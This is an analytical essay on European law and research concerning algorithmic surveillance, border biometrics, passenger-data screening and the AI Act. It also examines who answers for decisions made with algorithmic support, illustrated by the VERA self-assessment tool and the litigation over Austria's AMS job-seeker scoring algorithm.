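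Their 2021 article extends the argument to data mining in general. In a 2018 case about British mass surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that oversight must cover the search terms an intelligence service uses to filter communications. The EU's Court of Justice had required at least an indirect link between the people under surveillance and serious crime. Adensamer and Klausner inferred that a program that simply looks for patterns in everyone's data cannot be lawful, because it has neither search terms that anyone could review nor a link to a crime.

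Their article cites only the first ruling in the British case. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which rehears important cases, replaced that ruling on 25 May 2021. Milford (2021) summarised the judgment as finding that bulk interception of communications may be compatible with human rights in principle. States have wide discretion over the type of system they need, but less over its safeguards, which the court tests against eight criteria. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the British system failed because, among other defects, no independent body authorised the interception. Voorhoof (2021), in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber)*, also reports that the court confirmed a violation. The judgment supports Adensamer and Klausner's demand for oversight at every stage, but it also allows a state to collect data on people it doesn't suspect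 of anything.

The PNR ruling of 2022 had a similarly mixed result. The Court of Justice upheld the directive, so Adensamer and Klausner's prediction of 2019 was wrong. The court accepted that the police may screen everyone on flights into and out of the EU, because exempting some groups would defeat the purpose. But it upheld the directive only on a narrow reading:

- The police may compare passengers only with databases of wanted people and objects. The Court of Justice of the European Union expressly rejected a reading that would allow "data mining" in other databases.
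- The offences must be terrorism or serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel.
- Countries may screen all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise they have to select particular routes, travel patterns or airports.
- They may not keep every passenger's data for five years. After six months they need objective evidence of a risk, according to the court's press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

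The court did not accept Adensamer and Klausner's principle that the police need a suspicion before they analyse someone's data, but it adopted much of their case against open-ended analysis.

### Human control and the AI Act

The EU's Police Directive restricts decisions made by software alone if they have adverse legal effects on people or significantly affect them. Adensamer and Klausner conclude that a human must always be involved in a decision such as searching someone, and must understand the software well enough to control it. This is stricter than the directive itself, which lets national law allow fully automated decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. But their reading makes practical sense, because if an officer cannot judge what the software flags, her approval adds nothing, and it may become unclear who is responsible for the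 result.

It is uncertain whether officers can meet this standard. Adensamer and Klausner cite a study in which staff of a child welfare hotline noticed errors in an algorithm and reacted appropriately. They also cite case studies from the Netherlands and the UK suggesting that even professionals who work with models may never understand them in depth.

The Court of Justice came close to their position in a ruling on air passengers. Staff must review every hit individually, using clear criteria and keeping written records, and the police must give the human result preference over the automated one. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria without human review. It reasoned that it might be impossible to tell why such a program had flagged someone, which would make the review pointless and could deprive the person of a remedy. The ruling's wording leaves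 some room for models that learn once and then stay fixed, but the court's reasoning about opacity would also apply to many of them.

Adensamer and Klausner wrote before the EU had a specific law on AI. The AI Act of 2024 prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" makes the ban narrow, because police can argue that an arrest record is an objective fact. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places that don't assess individuals, so the Austrian burglary models would remain legal.

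The Act also prohibits the police from using live face recognition in public spaces, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects of listed serious crimes. These uses need a basis in national law and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or independent authority. The Austrian police compare stored images with a database, which is not live recognition. The Act generally requires authorisation for these later searches too, but not for the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts about the offence. This is probably the most common reason to run a crime-scene picture through a database. The Act therefore does little to address Adensamer's complaint that Austria introduced face recognition without a new legal basis.

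### The missing remedy against a false match

The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantee an effective remedy, meaning a way for people to challenge violations of their rights. Adensamer and Klausner argue that travellers have no such remedy against a false biometric match. In the UK, an asylum seeker facing transfer to another European country may have to prove that a fingerprint match is wrong.

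Data protection law gives people the right to have incorrect data about them corrected. But the EES regulation does not provide for storing the result when a border guard checks a traveller's fingerprints. Adensamer and Klausner agree with this, because authorities should not keep data they don't need. Without a stored result, however, the traveller has nothing to correct, so Adensamer and Klausner call for a separate right to dispute the match.

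The PNR ruling similarly requires that passengers whom the software flags be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The court must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence, and so must the passenger, unless state security prevents it. These rules apply to PNR data, but the reasoning would apply equally to fingerprints.

Travellers reported a different kind of error in 2026. The EES sometimes fails to record a person's exit and then wrongly shows that she has overstayed the limit of 90 days in any 180, according to Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (2026). She can ask the national data authorities for a correction, as EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026) explains. The right to correction works here, at least in theory, because there is a faulty record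 to correct.

A traveller whom border guards turn away after a false match can also appeal under the Schengen Borders Code, which governs entry to the passport-free area. Adensamer and Klausner do not discuss this option. The appeal does not suspend the refusal, so she will usually have to pursue it from abroad, and she may not know that a match was the reason. By August 2026 border guards had refused more than 50,000 entries under the EES, over 1,500 of them because the person posed what the Commission called a serious security risk. The Commission's totals do not show how many refusals followed a biometric match, or how many of those matches were false.

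## Who answers for decisions made with algorithmic support

A border guard who turns a traveller away because of a false match relies on a system she did not choose and cannot inspect. Caseworkers in welfare offices, banks and personnel departments are increasingly in the same position. In *Computer Says No* (2021), Adensamer and colleagues ask who is responsible when such a decision is wrong, and their German chapter of 2022 adds an example.

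### Responsibility and accountability

Researchers often define responsibility and accountability in terms of each other. Adensamer and colleagues draw on a literature review by McGrath and Whitty, who define responsibility as "an obligation to satisfactorily perform a task" and accountability as "liability for ensuring a task is satisfactorily done". When the head of a benefits office asks a caseworker to check applications, the caseworker becomes responsible for checking them, but the head still has to answer to the ministry if the office gets them wrong. Managers can delegate responsibility, but they usually cannot delegate accountability that comes from the law or the organisation's rules.

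In the German chapter, Adensamer and colleagues mostly use *Verantwortung* for responsibility and *Rechenschaft* for accountability, but note that the German words don't mean quite the same as the English ones. They don't always keep to the distinction in English either. In one passage, they argue that employees "cannot be held accountable" for a discriminatory system, then justify this with a principle about responsibility. The difference matters because a caseworker may be blameless for a faulty score and still owe the applicant an explanation.

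### The argument

Adensamer and colleagues describe three problems that arise when an organisation introduces algorithmic decision support (ADS): staff lack training, they lack authority, and nobody has assigned some of the responsibilities. Together these amount to an argument in four steps:

1. People can answer for a decision only as far as they understand how it came about and can change it.
2. ADS often leaves the staff who use it without the necessary understanding or authority.
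3. These staff therefore cannot bear ultimate responsibility for the resulting decisions.
4. Responsibility has to move to the people who chose, built and check the system. If nobody assigns it to them, a responsibility vacuum arises, in which nobody in practice answers for the decision.

The argument starts from the principle that "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making". An employer can hold a caseworker accountable if she rejects foreign applicants out of prejudice, but not if it orders her to use a model that discriminates and gives her no means of examining the model or its data. The German version makes the principle easier to apply, because she only needs to be able to have a fault corrected, for example by reporting it to a developer who has to act on her report.

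Under this principle, a caseworker still does wrong if she notices that the software has the wrong age for an applicant and signs the refusal anyway. Even if she had no access to the database, reporting the error was within her scope.

Adensamer and colleagues support the claim that staff lack understanding and authority mainly with research on working conditions. Managers usually decide to introduce the software without involving the staff who will use it. Staff then move from judging individual files to supervising a computer system, often without the training or time to do so. In Angèle Christin's study of courts and newsrooms, managers praised their new systems as effective and modern, while employees avoided them where they could.

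Psychological research suggests that even staff with the authority to object may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice without checking it. In a laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants used a program that helped them diagnose faults. After working well for a while, the program began to give wrong advice, and all participants monitored it too little to some extent. Another experiment suggests that people can shift the blame for a bad outcome more easily if they delegated the task to a machine rather than a person.

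But people can also trust software too little. After seeing it fail, they lose trust in it faster than they would in a human adviser, and may then ignore it even when it would help them. This aversion decreases if they can influence the result even slightly. The research therefore shows that staff find it hard to judge when to follow the computer, not that they always follow it.

Managers, developers, testers, auditors, security specialists and caseworkers all contribute to a decision, and some of them work for other companies. Philosophers call a related difficulty the "many-hands problem", in which a group is responsible collectively but nobody can work out each member's share. Adensamer and colleagues want organisations to decide who is responsible for what before they introduce the system, because an applicant who has just lost her benefits cannot work this out herself.

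### Evidence and objections

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's 2020 study of the child welfare hotline is the best counterexample to the claim that people using ADS often lack understanding. The scores influenced which reports of possible maltreatment the staff chose to investigate, but the staff reacted appropriately to the algorithm's errors. They were free to disagree with the scores, and presumably knew enough about each report to have something to compare the score with. The study therefore fits the principle that responsibility depends on understanding and authority, but it weakens the claim that ADS often takes these away. Adensamer and colleagues give no figures for that claim.

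In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked them more thoroughly and were less prone to automation bias. Caseworkers may therefore check less carefully if their organisation tells them that the software's mistakes are not their fault. Adensamer and colleagues use the finding to recommend direct contact between staff and the people they decide about, but do not discuss the difficulty it poses for their main argument. The finding and the argument are compatible if the organisation holds caseworkers accountable for checking each case properly and holds others accountable for the model. This only works if the caseworkers have enough time to check.

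In *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability* (2024), Besio, Fedtke and colleagues use a different distinction, between responsibility and accountability, which they take from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They argue that algorithms absorb uncertainty in an organisation's decisions. For example, a counsellor who reads that a job seeker has "low chances" works from this result and no longer deals with the doubtful data behind it. In this sense an algorithm can take responsibility, but nobody can hold it accountable for errors.

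Adensamer and colleagues could not accept this wording, because they require that a responsible person be able to understand and question the system. The disagreement is partly about words, but Besio and colleagues also argue that responsibility becomes fragmented across people and technology, and that who is accountable becomes highly controversial. If they are right, a list of duties will not end the dispute about blame after a serious error, but it can still establish in advance who has to deal with the consequences.

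An error may also be nobody's fault. A model that is right about 80% of job seekers is wrong about one in five, even if the developers tested it properly, the managers had good reasons to buy it and the counsellor saw nothing unusual. The distinction between responsibility and accountability helps here, because an organisation can be liable for correcting an error and compensating the person affected even if nobody neglected a task.

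### The guidelines and VERA

In their 2021 guidelines, Adensamer and Klausner list seven areas in which an organisation must assign tasks: the decision to introduce the system, its integration into existing procedures, development, daily use, security, data management and evaluation. They also recommend formal channels for complaints, explain the relevant data protection law, and set technical requirements such as documentation and the ability to change the system. The guidelines end with a list of questions for organisations to work through.

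The web tool VERA addresses some of the same issues. Users answer five blocks of questions, and the tool then compares the answers and lists possible problems in six sections. In the German chapter, Adensamer and colleagues test it on an invented recruitment firm whose owners plan to match job seekers with vacancies automatically. VERA flags that nobody is responsible for data protection complaints, and that one owner would help to evaluate a system whose data and security she manages. It does not detect that the working group running the project has no clear place in the firm's hierarchy.

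The following example, also invented, is an employment office where counsellors have to answer for scores that they cannot correct.

| Block | What VERA asks | The office's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is involved with the system? | Management, counsellors, the IT department and a software company |
| 2 | Who has which task? | Management decided to introduce the system and integrates it. The company develops it and the counsellors use it. The IT department handles security, data and evaluation. |
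| 3 | Who has to solve problems and bear the consequences? | Management for missed targets and poor integration, the IT department for security breaches, the counsellors for incorrect use, and nobody for data protection complaints |
| 4 | Who may stop or change what? | Management may stop the system or change how the office uses it. The IT department may correct data and order security measures. |
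| 5 | Who can communicate with and complain to whom? | Everyone can go to management, but counsellors have no channel to the IT department or the company |

From these answers, VERA's six sections should produce roughly the following results:

- **Tasks that nobody has:** none.
- **Evaluation that is not independent:** the IT department evaluates a system whose data and security it manages.
- **Responsibility without the matching task:** none.
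- **Problems for which nobody is responsible:** data protection complaints.
- **Responsibility without authority:** the counsellors answer for incorrect use, but only management can change how the office uses the system.
- **Missing channels:** counsellors cannot report a suspicious score to the people who could correct it.

An office using VERA would find the central problem only indirectly. Block 3 has no question about who answers for a wrong score, so the office has to enter the counsellors under "incorrect use", even though a counsellor who follows a wrong score as instructed is using the system correctly. Block 4 has no question about who may overrule a score in a single case, so an office that lets counsellors override every score could give the same answers as one that forbids it. VERA also has no questions about training, which is equally important in the argument. Because block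 3 combines solving a problem with bearing its consequences, the tool does not separate responsibility from accountability.

Adensamer and colleagues acknowledge that the tool best suits organisations with a hierarchy and some division of labour. They present its output as a starting point for discussion, not a final assessment.

They had planned to test the guidelines and VERA in case studies, but shelved these because of the pandemic. Instead they held informal discussions with researchers from several fields and with representatives of employees (the Chamber of Labour) and employers (the Federation of Austrian Industries). These discussions were useful for judging whether the tool was practical, but they could not show whether organisations that use VERA assign responsibility better than others, so its effect is untested. In mid-2021 the tool was on the Chamber of Labour's website.

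### The AMS algorithm

The best-known Austrian case is the AMS algorithm, which the public employment service (AMS) began developing in 2016. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, the algorithm calculated the probability that a job seeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. It used ten kinds of data, including age, gender, nationality, education, health, care duties and previous career, but not motivation, addiction, debts or housing. It then placed job seekers in groups with high, medium or low chances.

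The AMS wanted to concentrate support on the middle group. People in the lowest group could still use 90 to 95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. A wrong score could therefore prevent someone from gaining a qualification.

In a short passage on the system in *Computer Says No*, Adensamer and colleagues rely on a 2020 study by Doris Allhutter and colleagues, who concluded that counsellors needed more training to object to scores they disagreed with. Counsellors had to explain their decision only when they rejected a score, so each objection took time away from talking to job seekers. The German chapter leaves this passage out.

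In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. Counsellors throughout the country would have had to use the system from that month. The authority also regarded the scores as automated decisions, which the GDPR bans in most cases. Internal rules gave counsellors the final decision, but the authority thought some might simply adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020 because counsellors would make the decisions, and the authority appealed.

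While the appeal was pending, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. Banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. In December 2023 the court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank's behaviour depends decisively on it. Otherwise customers would have had no one to turn to. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency could have refused on the ground that the bank made the decision. The court filled this responsibility vacuum by placing duties on the organisation that produces the score, much as Adensamer and colleagues would.

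Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the judgment to the AMS algorithm. It agreed with the AMS that existing law allowed the agency to process the data for this purpose. But it annulled the 2020 ruling because the score could still be decisive, even if counsellors had the final say and their instructions and training showed that it was not the only basis for a decision. The lower court had to establish how counsellors would actually use the score.

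On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land reports that the court found counsellors were allowed, and even required, to depart from the score when their own assessment differed. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Every regional office had someone who could check whether a score was plausible, and the offices monitored how often counsellors changed scores so they could step in if anyone accepted them routinely. The court saw no sign that the scores would be decisive.

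The counsellors thus had the authority that the invented employment office denied its staff. It is less clear whether they would have had enough time to use it. Compulsory use never began, so the court had to rely largely on rules and safeguards, which do not show what counsellors do when they are short of time. The court found the system lawful partly because the counsellors were responsible for the assessment. This gives employers who want to avoid the ban on automated decisions a reason to make their staff responsible, an incentive Adensamer and her colleagues would probably dislike. Under the SCHUFA judgment, however, a merely formal final say will not be enough to avoid the ban.

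Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said after the ruling that the tool would have made support faster and more effective, and that the court had confirmed that the AMS acted lawfully. He accused critics of prejudging the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The AMS had deleted all the data and development work in autumn 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros, and Kopf ruled out reviving the system. The authority could still file an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Eurofound also describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, although the tool no longer exists.

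### Human oversight under the AI Act

Some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come close to the conditions in Adensamer and her colleagues' argument. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at the workplace.

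The Act also reduces the problem for the people affected. In many high-risk areas, they can demand that the organisation that made the decision explain the system's role, and it can no longer refer them to the developer. But the Act does not require the organisation to decide who inside it answers for a wrong decision, which is the question VERA raises. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

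It is uncertain whether the AMS algorithm would have fallen under these rules. They cover AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, which could include support for job seekers. But the Act applies only to software that meets its definition of AI, and the AMS used a regression, a conventional statistical method. Kopf said that today one would probably use AI instead.
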